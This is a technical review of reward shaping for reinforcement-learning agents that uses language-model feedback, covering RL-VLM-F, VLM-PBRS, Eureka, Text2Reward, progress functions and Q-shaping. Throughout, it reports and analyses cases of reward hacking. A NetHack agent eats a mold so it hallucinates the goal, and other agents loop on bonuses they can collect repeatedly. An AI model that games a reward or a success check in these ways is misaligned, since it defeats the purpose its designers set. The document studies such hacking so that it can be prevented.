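In one task, the agent received a base reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. With the score added to this reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations, and then to stay near a monster until the monster looked like the oracle. The program that checks for success accepted this. An agent trained on the base reward alone did not learn to do this, and with a slightly reworded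 prompt the agent went down the dungeon as intended. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward caused the behaviour on its own. Using the score as a potential would not have ruled it out, because the base reward itself gives 50 for a hallucinated oracle.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to images. The method repeatedly draws random pairs of images from the agent's experience. A vision-language model (Gemini-Pro, or GPT-4V for folding cloth) describes how well each image achieves the goal, then chooses between them. The fitted score is the only reward, and the method recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer each time it updates the score.

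The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer and straightening a rope, with five runs each. Agents trained on the fitted score did better than agents trained on CLIP similarity or on 0-to-1 ratings of single images from the model that made the comparisons. In the drawer task, most of these ratings were 0, so a network trained on them learned to predict 0 everywhere. Comparisons avoid this problem, because one of two bad images is usually still better than the other. In six of the seven tasks, agents trained on the fitted score did at least as well as agents whose score came from correct labels.

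The labels were most accurate when the two images showed very different amounts of progress. The fitted score dipped many times even during a successful attempt, and when the robot had to sweep a cube into a hole, the score did not peak at the point of greatest progress. If such a score is the only reward, the agent can get the most reward by staying at the wrong peak.

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared fitted scores with ratings, embedding similarity and reward functions that a language model wrote as code. They tested all four methods on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World, with ten runs per setting and no other reward. Only the fitted scores worked in all four domains. Ratings did nearly as well in the short web tasks, reward code depended on a useful symbolic description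 of the state, and embedding similarity did worst.

The fitted scores also correlated more strongly with the agents' value functions from late in training than with earlier ones. In Wordle, they correlated almost perfectly with the values of a near-optimal strategy. These correlations are good evidence that the scores would make useful potentials, although the experiments used them only as direct rewards.

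In the same paper's NetHack experiments, the experimenters replaced the division by N³ with a prompt that asked the model to favour exploration. Performance collapsed unless the program kept collecting labels during training and scored sequences of observations rather than single ones. A potential would face the same problem if its labels became outdated.

### Differences without a base reward

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, took the step from scores to differences. A language model compares written descriptions of consecutive states, and the agent receives

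rₜ = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁),

where σ is the fitted score. They call this a potential-based reward, as does Lin in a later thesis on the same work. Müller and Kudenko object that the method differs from potential-based shaping and can therefore lead to suboptimal policies.

Müller and Kudenko are right, because the formula has no discount factor, although the agents discount with γ = 0.99, and there is no base reward whose optimal policies the shaping could preserve. The split used for VIP also applies here, so in a long task the agent learns to maximise the model's score, even where that score is wrong. If episodes end, the final score also stays in the return, since nothing sets it to zero.

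In most of the experiments, Lin and colleagues also subtracted a constant from the reward at each step, because they found that both the differences and the raw scores led to reward hacking without it. This penalty could have served as a base reward. If an episode can end early only at the goal, the best policy under a step penalty is to get there as fast as possible. Adding the discount factor and setting the final score to zero would then have made the method potential-based.

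Differences still had a practical advantage over raw scores. In a grid world with one locked door, agents learned from differences with every penalty tested, but many of those penalties prevented learning from raw scores. This makes sense because a raw score has to be balanced against the penalty. If a state near the goal has a score of 1.5, for example, an agent waiting there gains 0.5 per step with a penalty of 1 and loses 0.1 per step with a penalty of 1.6. With differences, an agent that waits always receives the full penalty.

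### What happens when the labels are inconsistent

Lin and colleagues' main theoretical result is that as a model's answers to a repeated question approach an even split between two states, the fitted scores of those states converge to the same value. This follows from the formula for the best fit, because ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The agent then gets no reward from the scores for moving between the two states, so they neither guide nor mislead it on that step. In a test with even splits for one part of a grid, the scores became flat there and kept rising correctly elsewhere.

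The result does not help with consistent mistakes. If a model prefers the wrong state every time, the fitted difference is large and has the wrong sign, however often the program repeats the question.

Fitting can correct scattered errors even without repeated questions, because the network learns from many similar pairs. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 pairs that each model ranked correctly in three grid worlds, followed by the percentage for the fitted score.

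| Grid world | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked door | 69 → 77 | 76 → 89 | 93 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| One locked door | 54 → 55 | 65 → 74 | 89 → 97 | 98 → 98 |
| Two locked doors | 58 → 66 | 60 → 66 | 90 → 96 | 99 → 99 |

With labels from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, agents trained on score differences learned fastest and reached the highest returns. With labels from the two weaker models, agents trained on either differences or raw scores failed in the worlds with locked doors. In three MuJoCo tasks, which simulate robots and other moving bodies, differences were mostly about as good as raw scores or slightly better, but raw scores did better in some cases with the weaker models. Lin and colleagues suspect that the cause was the prompt for a hopping robot. That prompt had the models compare speeds, which led the weaker ones to favour hopping faster over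 simply moving forward.

Asking Mixtral about each pair five times improved learning in all four tasks tested. In the grid world with two locked doors, Lin and colleagues also simulated a judge that is right 60% of the time. With ten answers per pair, the average return rose from 0 to nearly the optimum. However, they inserted the errors at random into each copy of the labels, which made the errors independent. The majority of ten such answers is right for 63% of pairs, wrong for 17%, and tied for the rest. A real model's errors tend to repeat, so further answers would help less.

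An earlier workshop version, *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), also tested changes to the size of the differences. One variant kept only the sign of each difference and gave a reward of fixed size, which, like clipping, can let an agent gain reward by going around a loop of states. None of the variants generally did better than the unmodified differences.

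### Separate scores for each member of a team

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to teams, where a shared reward doesn't show which agent contributed to a success. The language model judges each transition from one agent's viewpoint, on the assumption that the agent's teammates will act optimally. Each agent's reward is the change in its own fitted score, again without a discount factor. An agent that stands still gets zero reward, even if a teammate's move changes the score.

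This exception breaks the cancellation even without discounting. Suppose two agents have to press two switches. One agent steps towards the free switch and earns a reward of 1. While it stands still, its teammate turns towards the same switch, which lowers the first agent's score by 1, but the first agent receives no penalty. It then steps towards the other switch and earns another 1. If the teammate keeps changing direction, the first agent can keep collecting rewards without pressing either switch.

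This failure did not occur in the experiments. In the two-switch task, agents trained with labels from GPT-4o reached the optimal return within 250,000 steps. In a rescue task, one agent had to clear rubble and another had to treat victims. Labels from all the language models led to the optimum, even those from Llama 3.1 8B. In a third task, where five pistons had to push a ball to the left, the Llama models' labels worked better than GPT-4o's because GPT-4o had trouble with the physics.

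The prompt for the rescue task gave the model a lot of help by stating which piece of rubble blocked which passage and which victims to treat first. Each setting had only three runs. Lin and colleagues note that QMIX and VDN, which learned from the sparse team reward, improved much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, after the comparison had ended. The results therefore show faster early learning, but they do not show that the final policy is better than what QMIX and VDN could reach.

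### VLM-PBRS: a fitted score as a true potential

Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, adds the missing parts. The tasks have their own sparse reward, and the shaping reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with the agent's own γ of 0.99. The potential is zero at terminal states and otherwise

Φ(s) = λ / (1 + exp(−r(s))),

with λ = 0.9. The fraction is the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The factor λ keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, as their 2025 paper recommends.

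Training starts with 10,000 steps of unguided exploration. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program draws 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience, and the vision-language model labels which image in each pair better achieves a short goal description, such as "Open a drawer." A run of a million steps uses about 5,000 labels. After each update of the score, the program recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

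Müller and Kudenko used Ovis2, a 16-billion-parameter model, for four Meta-World tasks and Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, for three tasks in a simulated kitchen. Both models run on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor. They compared their method mainly with RL-VLM-F, whose score they added directly to the sparse reward. They ran each setting five times and measured success by the discounted sparse reward.

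To check the labels, they took 100 images from successful attempts at each task and had the model compare every pair in both orders. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, how often the model chose the second image, and how learning compared with learning from the sparse reward alone.

| Task | Correct | Second image chosen | Score as potential | Score as direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
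| Press button | 59.4% | 80.9% | faster | hindered |
| Open window | 54.7% | 93.6% | faster | faster |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | 93.4% | slightly faster | worse |
| Open door | 48.5% | 88.6% | slightly faster | worse |
| Open microwave | 75.3% | 39.5% | faster | faster |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | 40.8% | faster | hindered |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | 55.9% | faster | hindered |

In the button and window tasks, all runs with the potential approached the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. In the button task, they did so faster than runs with a hand-written reward that uses the exact positions of the objects. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable, even though the labels were better.

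### How much information the biased labels contain

Ovis2's labels are more useful than they look, because the training pairs are in random order and the model's preference for the second image largely cancels out. The more informative labels are those where the model chose the first image despite this bias. The labels look almost worthless because a judge that always chose the second image would be right in 49.5% of these comparisons.

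The published counts allow an estimate of how accurate these labels were. For the window, the model chose the first image 639 times. It was right about 5,470 times overall, 520 more than if it had always chosen the second image. Each correct choice of the first image adds one to this difference and each wrong choice subtracts one, so about 580 of the 639 choices must have been right. That is roughly 90%, which explains how labels with an overall accuracy of 54.7% could be useful.

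The same calculation gives about three quarters for the button, a little under half for the door and about a third for the drawer. The drawer labels were therefore worse than random ones, and a score that fits them well would tend to favour the wrong images. The slight gain over the sparse reward in the drawer task probably has another cause.

These accuracies are for images from successful attempts. During training, the model compares images from the agent's attempts so far, and early on these may show little progress. The higher accuracy in the kitchen may also be partly due to the prompt, which instructed the model to look first at the state of the target object and then at the gripper's distance from it. Müller and Kudenko defined the correct answer in the same way.

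They argue that a weaker signal does no harm because only the order of the shaping rewards matters. This is hard to reconcile with their 2025 results, in which the offset of a potential often determined whether an agent learned at all. In two other tests, learning was slowest with 5 labels per batch but about equally fast with 10, 20 or 40, and a loss function designed for noisy labels brought no improvement.

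### Deliberately wrong labels

To study label quality separately, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the correct answers and gave wrong ones at a fixed rate. They ran 20 agents per setting on the door task, with label accuracies from 100% to 0%. Agents learned faster with more accurate labels, but they still learned to collect the sparse reward when every label was wrong, which is consistent with the theorem.

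The paper's descriptions of the other results are hard to reconcile. It states that agents with label accuracies below 50% tended to do worse early on than with the sparse reward alone, but later that all runs with the potential outperformed the sparse reward. It then describes improvements in learning speed as starting at an accuracy of 60%. The first two statements are compatible if the agents with bad labels started slowly and then overtook those trained on the sparse reward alone. But then the potential also helped below 60%, which conflicts with the third statement unless that statement refers only to early learning.

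Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a wrong potential may make exploration more efficient. A small penalty on each step could explain this. Random labels push all scores towards the same value, and a constant potential of 0.45 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.0045 on every ordinary step. If the value estimates start near zero, this makes familiar actions look slightly worse than untried ones, so the agent explores more. The penalty could also explain the small gains in the drawer and door tasks. The paper doesn't test a constant potential, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the penalty and how much from the labels.

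### What the comparison with RL-VLM-F shows

Müller and Kudenko attribute the failures of the direct score to labelling errors that reward the wrong behaviour. This is plausible, but the two methods also add very different amounts of reward. The potential adds or subtracts at most 0.9 in total over an episode. According to the listed settings, the direct score lies between 0 and 1 and the agent receives it on every step, so with γ = 0.99 it can add almost 100. Multiplying the direct score by 0.01 would have made the comparison fairer.

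It is also unclear whether the direct score changed the optimal policy or only slowed learning. The sparse reward in these tasks is 1 for each step the object is in its goal position, so an agent at the goal receives 1 plus the score. No wrong state can give more reward per step, but one can still be the better choice if it is closer. For example, a state with a score of 0.9 that is 10 steps away is worth about 81 in a long task, while a goal with a score of 0.2 that is 50 steps away is worth about 73 if the states on the way score zero. If the score's errors are less extreme, reaching the goal remains optimal, and the agent may not have found it yet.

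Episodes in these tasks end only when time runs out, after 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in the kitchen. The program sets the final potential to zero. Because of discounting, leaving it at 0.9 would have added at most 0.006 to the return in Meta-World and 0.05 in the kitchen. The experiments therefore hardly test this rule, which matters far more in tasks that an agent can end early.

Five runs are also few for tasks like these. With the sparse reward alone, an agent that reaches the goal by chance soon learns the optimal policy, while one that never reaches it stays at zero, so the average depends mostly on how many of the five agents happen to reach the goal. If two methods with five runs each are equally effective and seven of the ten runs succeed, there is still a one in six chance that one method has five successes and the other has two. Large and repeated differences, such as those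 in the button task, are more convincing than the slight gains in the drawer and door tasks. The 20-run test of label accuracy is stronger evidence, but it covers only one task.

The results show that small open models can provide useful guidance in simple scenes with a fixed camera, but not that RL-VLM-F fails as originally designed. Wang and colleagues used larger models and a two-stage prompt, and made the robot invisible in the Meta-World images to focus the model's comparisons on the object. With labels of that quality, a direct score might do as well as a potential. Müller and Kudenko could have tested this at any level of accuracy with the program that had the correct answers, but they used it only for the potential.

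## Potential and progress functions written as code

A language model can write a short program that computes the score of a state. This takes fewer answers from the model than fitting a network to compute the score, which takes thousands. The program normally gives a state the same number every time, and a person can read it line by line, while a fitted network is hard to inspect. However, the program needs the state as named variables, such as the positions of objects, and can't easily work from camera images.

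### Reward code and potential code

The prompt typically lists the variables the code may read, describes the task in a sentence or two, and specifies the function's inputs and outputs. The program then runs the model's code and sends any error messages back to the model for correction.

The same request can produce a reward or a potential. In DoorKey, a grid-world task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. A simple reward function might look like this:

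```
def reward(previous, s):
    r = 0.0
    if s.has_key and not previous.has_key:
        r += 0.2
    # door_state: 0 = open, 1 = closed, 2 = locked
    if s.door_state == 0 and previous.door_state != 0:
        r += 0.3
    return r
```

The program adds the result to a base reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that keeps dropping the key and picking it up earns 0.2 on every second step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is about 10, ten times the reward for reaching the goal. Repeatedly opening and closing the door yields about 15.

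A potential for the same task scores situations, not events:

```
def potential(s):
    if s.door_state == 0:
        return 0.5
    if s.has_key:
        return 0.2
    return 0.0
```

The program gives a reward of 0.99 × potential(s′) − potential(s) and sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Picking up the key now adds 0.198. Dropping it one step later subtracts 0.2, which discounting reduces to 0.198, so the agent gains nothing from doing both.

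Using the first function as a potential would be safe but nearly useless. The function returns 0.2 only at the moment the agent picks up the key, so the agent would get 0.198 for the pick-up and lose 0.2 on the next step, even if it still had the key. A designer who wants a useful potential therefore has to ask for a function that measures the agent's progress.

### Text2Reward and Eureka

Two well-known systems use language models to write reward code. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2024) describes the environment to GPT-4 as Python classes. For a robot pushing a chair, the resulting function subtracts the gripper's distance from the chair, adds 2 when the gripper is close to the upright chair, and gives −5 if the chair tilts too far. Feedback from running the code reduced the error rate from 10% to almost zero. People can also watch videos of the trained robot and ask for changes in plain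 language. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards performed about as well as expert-written ones or better. Simulated robots also learned six new movements, such as a backflip, with success rates of at least 94%.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 the environment's source code and searches for a good reward function. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and Eureka trains an agent on each and measures how well the agent performs the task. GPT-4 then receives the best function, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. After five rounds, Eureka keeps the best function overall. These rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

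The 1999 theorem covers neither system, because the generated code is the agent's entire reward and doesn't have the potential form. There is no base reward whose optimal policies shaping could preserve. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that bad model outputs can therefore change the optimal policy in both systems. It recommends that designers either use a potential or justify using a more general reward.

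One of the functions printed in the Eureka paper shows how easy it is to make a mistake. The function is for a robot hand that turns an object, and it includes a penalty for spinning the object at a speed v above 0.5. The penalty is 0.2 × exp(−5(v − 0.5)), which shrinks as the speed rises when it should grow. It falls from almost 0.2 just above the threshold to 0.016 at a speed of 1 and 0.0001 at a speed of 2.

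Eureka's search guards against such mistakes by discarding functions that lead to poor results on the task's own measure. This can work well, but each search takes up to 80 training runs, and a fault that doesn't lower the measured result can survive.

### Common faults in generated rewards

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined what goes wrong when a model writes a reward without such a large search. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote functions that add bonuses and penalties to the base reward, mostly for tasks in Minigrid. The agents trained with PPO for 3,000 episodes. In a second condition, the model could revise its function up to three times, each time after a trial run of 500 episodes. The table gives success rates in percent over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

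| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

A single attempt helped in two of these tasks and hurt in three. Results on the larger DoorKey map had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find out why they varied so much, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated functions and five random seeds. They attribute 96% of the variance to the choice of function, with an uncertainty interval of 66% to 100%.

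The most damaging fault was a bonus that the agent could collect on every step. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. With the study's γ of 0.99, an agent that walks forever can collect a discounted total of up to 2. Another function gave 0.01 per step for holding the key before the door was open, so an agent that never opens the door can also collect a discounted total of up to 1.

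The second common fault was misreading the environment. In Minigrid, action 0 means "turn left", but some functions treated the action numbers as directions of movement. Others read variables that the documentation didn't mention. A third fault, bonuses too small to have any effect, was rarer.

Penalties for lack of progress can also cause problems. One DoorKey function subtracted 0.02 per step late in the episode if the agent hadn't reached the goal. After three revisions, the model had replaced this with a penalty for 60 steps without movement, which an agent can avoid by moving back and forth. In LavaGap, an episode can also end in failure if the agent steps into lava. In such environments, a penalty on every step may make an early failure more attractive than a long search. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to −1 over an endless search, while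 ending the episode at once avoids this penalty. Wang and colleagues don't say whether this contributed to the poor results in LavaGap.

They initially gave the model warnings based on simple rules. One rule flagged reward hacking if the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The rule therefore raised an alarm in every round, and the model removed useful parts of its rewards. Removing the rule in Minigrid also raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs per condition.

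Much of the gain from revising came from better instructions. In a stricter comparison, the first attempts got the same full documentation and general warnings as the revisions. On the larger DoorKey map, Haiku reached 79.2% on first attempts and 94.6% after revision. Claude Opus 5 went from 91.1% to 99.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was already at 99.5% before revision. On KeyCorridor, revision helped the two stronger models but slightly hurt Haiku. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With full documentation, no accepted function used an invalid action number or an undocumented variable.

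Wang and colleagues state that their rewards have no guarantee of policy invariance, and didn't test potentials. A correctly implemented potential would have made walking in circles worthless in the long run, but it would not have corrected a misread variable or strengthened a bonus that was too small.

### Three kinds of potential from one dataset

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used code written by a language model as a potential in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*. They wanted one potential that would help with many tasks in the same environment, so they didn't tell the model what the agent's task would be. The potential was meant to capture general knowledge, such as that avoiding walls or collecting food is useful.

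Zhang and colleagues first trained an agent with the exploration bonus RND for 5 million steps and recorded 50 episodes after every 500,000 steps. They used a program to turn these recordings into text, then used a language model to build a potential in three ways.

For BK-CODE, the model receives a description of the environment and some recorded behaviour, and writes a Python function of the current observation and up to five earlier observations and actions. The program runs this function on sampled recordings, then gives the model the resulting values and their components and prompts it for an improved version. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and several chances to fix it. The loop stops after 20 rounds because further rounds tended to add unnecessary or inaccurate code.

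For BK-PREF, the model compares pairs of five-step recordings. A neural network uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn a potential for each step, so that the preferred recording has the higher total. When the model has no preference, an additional training term pushes the two totals closer together.

For BK-GOAL, the model lists goals that an agent in each recording might reach. During later training, the program retrieves the goals for the three recordings most similar to the agent's recent history. The potential is the highest cosine similarity between the text of this history and any of those goals.

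| | BK-CODE | BK-PREF | BK-GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of model calls | 50 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Cost with GPT-4 | $18 | $90 | $54 |
| Training time on one task | 6.6 hours | 6.7 hours | 25.4 hours |
| Needs text descriptions during training | no | no | yes |
| Works with images | no | yes | yes |

In Minigrid, the agents had to walk to a particular object on maps 20 to 30 cells wide, compared with the usual 5 to 8. All three potentials generally led to faster learning than four exploration bonuses, two of which also used language. The advantage persisted when the target was purple or a key, even though the recordings came from tasks whose targets were neither. This is less surprising given that the language model didn't know any task's target when it produced the potentials.

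In each Crafter task, the agent got a base reward only for one achievement, such as making a wooden pickaxe. BK-PREF and BK-GOAL did better than the exploration bonuses on most of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not test BK-CODE there because the observations are images.

Code was the least robust of the three. When the agent had to visit two objects in order, or pick an object up, BK-CODE was less stable than the other variants and did worse on some tasks. Its performance also dropped the most when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, partly because the weaker model's code crashed more often. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters couldn't write working code, but its preferences and goals were only slightly less useful than those of the GPT models. The success of newer models on DoorKey suggests that crashes are now a smaller problem.

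The function's name may be another cause of the instability. Zhang and colleagues called it `compute_reward` because they thought the model would understand that name better, although the program used the result as a potential. The name may have encouraged the model to write code that scores events, and a potential that scores events has little lasting effect. They did not compare this with asking the model for a measure of progress.

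The tests show faster learning, but they don't measure how much of the gain came from using the scores as a potential, because no agent received the same scores directly as rewards. The comparison also leaves out the 5 million steps of data collection. Zhang and colleagues compared results across map sizes after only 2 million steps, so the method is worthwhile mainly if one potential can be used for many tasks.

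The paper's proof of policy invariance sums the shaping rewards over an infinite number of steps, so no final term remains. The paper doesn't mention setting the potential to zero when an episode ends. In BK-GOAL, the potential left over would be a similarity of at most 1, which probably would have mattered little because the program multiplied the base reward by 10. The code in BK-CODE, however, could return values of any size.

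### A bug in the potential

The potential for DoorKey given above depends on reading the door's state correctly. Minigrid uses 0 for an open door, 1 for a closed one and 2 for a locked one. A model could easily write

```
    if s.door_state:
        return 0.5
```

on the assumption that a non-zero value means "open". This code runs without errors and uses only documented variables, so the automatic checks by Wang and colleagues would probably not catch it. The function now gives 0.5 while the door is locked, whether or not the agent has the key, and 0.2 once the agent has opened the door with the key in hand. The table shows the reward that each function adds, with γ = 0.99.

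| Step | Reward code | Correct potential | Potential with bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.200 | 0.198 | −0.005 |
| Drop the key | 0 | −0.200 | −0.005 |
| Wait with the key at the locked door | 0 | −0.002 | −0.005 |
| Open the door | 0.300 | 0.295 | −0.302 |

The optimal policy is still to fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal. If this takes 30 steps, the base reward is worth 0.747 at the start. The buggy potential lowers every policy's return by 0.5, so the return is 0.247 for finishing and −0.5 for never finishing, which is still a difference of 0.747.

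But the agent has to find the goal before it can learn this. For example, a Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and initial values of zero stands at the door with the key and can only wait or open the door. The first time it opens the door, the value of doing so falls to −0.0302, so it prefers to wait when it next stands there. Each step of waiting lowers the value of waiting only slightly, so a greedy agent waits 63 steps before it tries the door again. Turning around or walking away would delay the next attempt further. With the correct potential, the first opening raises the value by 0.0295, so the agent opens the door again at the next opportunity.

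A different bug would remove the guarantee itself. The reward functions in the study by Wang and colleagues can store information during an episode, which is useful for giving a bonus only once. Suppose a model writes a potential function that does the same, returning 0.2 the first time it is called with the agent holding the key and 0 from then on. The program calls the function once when the agent picks up the key and again, for the same state, on the next step. The first call adds 0.198 to the reward, but the second returns 0, so nothing is subtracted and the agent keeps the bonus.

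This can change the optimal policy. In a level where the door is unlocked, the agent can reach the goal in 20 steps without the key, for a return of 0.826. If it picks up the key on step 5 and reaches the goal on step 30, its return is 0.937, of which 0.747 comes from the base reward and 0.190 from the bonus. The agent now does best by fetching a key it doesn't need, even though the program uses the correct formula. As with a model's random errors, storing the score on arrival fixes the problem.

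*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* describes a related risk in a system that prompts a language model for scores between 0 and 1 and limits the answers to that range. According to the paper, the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of answers are malformed or out of range. Limiting the range is harmless because the limited score is also a potential, but skipping the shaping reward whenever an answer is unusable would break the cancellation. Even a small share of skipped steps can matter if an agent can cause them deliberately.

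### Progress functions and visit counts

In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) ask a language model for simpler code and use it differently. A progress function returns one number for each part of a task, along with whether that number should rise or fall as the part progresses. For turning a cup with two robot hands, the parts are gripping the handles and rotating the cup. GPT-4 Turbo writes the function from a one-sentence task description, the list of variables and three helper functions for distances and rotations.

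The method, ProgressCounts, doesn't reward progress as such. The program divides the range of progress values into about 1,000 bins and counts how often the agent has visited each one. On every step it adds

λ / √N

to the base reward, where N is the number of visits to the new state's bin and λ is 0.001. A new stage of the task therefore earns more than a familiar one. The bins are finer for later parts of the task, which encourages exploration closer to the goal.

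The agent gets the bonus on reaching a bin, and the bonus is never subtracted later. Its size also depends on how often the agent has been there before, so this is not potential-based shaping. The bonus has less influence on behaviour as it shrinks with repeated visits. After 10,000 visits to a bin, it is 0.00001 per step, and if every bin has had that many visits, it can add at most 0.001 to any policy's return with γ = 0.99. Early in training it can still favour the wrong behaviour, and it stays larger in rarely visited bins.

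On Bi-DexHands, a set of 20 tasks for two simulated hands, ProgressCounts had an average success rate of 0.59, which the paper reports as 4% above Eureka. It chose the best of four functions for each task, whereas Eureka tried 80. Using the sum of the progress values directly as a reward gave 0.45, and counting visits in bins unrelated to progress gave 0.34. Results varied widely by task. On the kettle task, ProgressCounts succeeded in 83% of attempts and direct progress rewards in none, but on one of the catching tasks direct rewards succeeded in 88% and ProgressCounts in 76%.

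The two alternatives had one training run per task, compared with five for ProgressCounts. The direct reward also used the functions that had worked best with counts, which may have disadvantaged it. Sarukkai and colleagues did not test the progress values as a potential, although this would have required little more than subtracting each value from the next.

Two of their tests show typical mistakes in progress code. Without the helper functions, the model included the object's speed in its measure of progress for the catching task, and success fell from 76% to zero. When the model had to choose the bins itself, it guessed the wrong ranges for several variables in the cup task, and success fell from 97% to zero. In a potential, the first mistake would reward the agent for speeding up the object, then subtract that reward as the object slowed down. The second could leave the potential flat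 over most of the task and give the agent little guidance.

In Minigrid, Sarukkai and colleagues combined their counts with NovelD, an exploration bonus based on the change in novelty from one state to the next. The bonus resembles a difference of potentials, but it rewards increases without penalizing decreases, so the rewards don't cancel. NovelD limits repetition by giving the bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode. In the hardest maze, the agent reached the target score after 29 million steps when novelty was measured with progress-based counts, and after 72 million when it was measured with RND.

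### Advice in the value estimates

*From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) leaves the reward unchanged and incorporates the language model's output into the agent's value estimates. A neural network has no table of starting values to fill in, so Wu trains it to reproduce values supplied by the language model.

GPT-4o writes code that produces examples, each containing a state, an action and a Q-value. The Q-value is positive for actions that should help and zero or negative for those that should not. After 5,000 steps of exploration, the program trains the value network on these examples. It also moves the policy network towards the recommended actions and away from the discouraged ones. After another 10,000 steps, it drops the worse half of 20 agents and trains the rest as usual.

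According to the theorem in Wu's paper, a learner that received advice and one that didn't converge to the same Q-values if they learn from the same data. Those values are optimal for the recorded data, which may lack the actions needed to solve the task. This result is weaker than Wu's claim that the method is unbiased and guarantees optimality, whatever values the model supplies. However, the advice doesn't change the reward, and ordinary updates can correct wrong values if the agent later gathers enough data on every relevant action.

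The advice also influences what data the agent collects. In Wu's example, a robot arm is in front of a drawer, and the model gives very low values to moving backward or upward. To open the drawer, the robot has to move backward after gripping the handle. An agent that avoids this movement because of the advice may never record a successful pull, and the best policy for its data will leave the drawer closed. A misleading potential can delay learning in the same way. Q-shaping therefore has no clear advantage over a correct potential in this respect, though it can take advice about individual actions without the corrections that action-based potentials need.

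Another theorem gives the amount of data needed to correct wrong values. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas the experiments used neural networks and simulated robots with continuous movements.

Across 20 tasks, Q-shaping improved on the best of four standard algorithms by 16.87% on average. Wu also reports an average advantage of 253.80% over the better of Text2Reward and Eureka on four Meta-World tasks. But Eureka was run for only one round of 16 functions instead of its usual five rounds, so the comparison is weak evidence about the full Eureka method.

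More of the benefit seems to come from the advice than from dropping weak agents. Without either, the underlying algorithm failed to reach the required level within a million steps on three of the four Meta-World tasks. With advice alone, it succeeded on all four in 30,000 to 860,000 steps, and dropping the weaker agents reduced this to between 25,000 and 790,000. Wu did not separate the advice's effect on the value network from its effect on the policy network, so the improvement may come more from imitating recommended actions than from better value estimates.

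Wu hypothesizes that Q-shaping can recover from wrong advice and considers this confirmed. But GPT-4o's values were rated correct in every case checked, and the paper reports no test with deliberately wrong values, so it remains unclear how well Q-shaping recovers from bad advice in practice. Müller and Kudenko ran such a test on their potential by reversing every label.

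## Potentials built from plans and subgoals

A language model can also describe progress as a plan, an ordered list of subgoals such as "pick up the key", "unlock the door" and "walk to the goal". If the plan has K subgoals and the agent has completed k of them, a simple potential is Φ = k/K. The model only has to name the stages, which is easier than rating every state. But a plan can leave out a necessary step, include a useless one or put the steps in an impossible order. Computing k also requires a reliable way to detect when the agent has completed a subgoal.

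### How much a wrong plan matters

In *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) tested flawed plans that came from people, not language models. Experts described the possible actions in each task, and a planning program turned the descriptions into subgoals. The agents learned tables of Q-values over 500,000 steps, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The potential was zero wherever an episode ended, including at the time limit.

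In the Household task, a robot must find the right key for each of two doors and recharge itself before entering the goal. The plan allows it to pick up any key. A longer version of the plan adds ten useless steps leading the robot to a key that opens nothing. In the plan for a crafting task based on Minecraft, the agent collects four pieces of wood before using any, although it can carry only one.

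The simple potential k/K works badly for long plans. Each completed subgoal adds the same 1/K, but the shaping then subtracts (1 − γ)Φ on every step without progress, and this deduction grows with k. After the agent completes a subgoal, the deductions use up the gain within n steps, where

γⁿ⁺¹ = Φ(before) / Φ(after).

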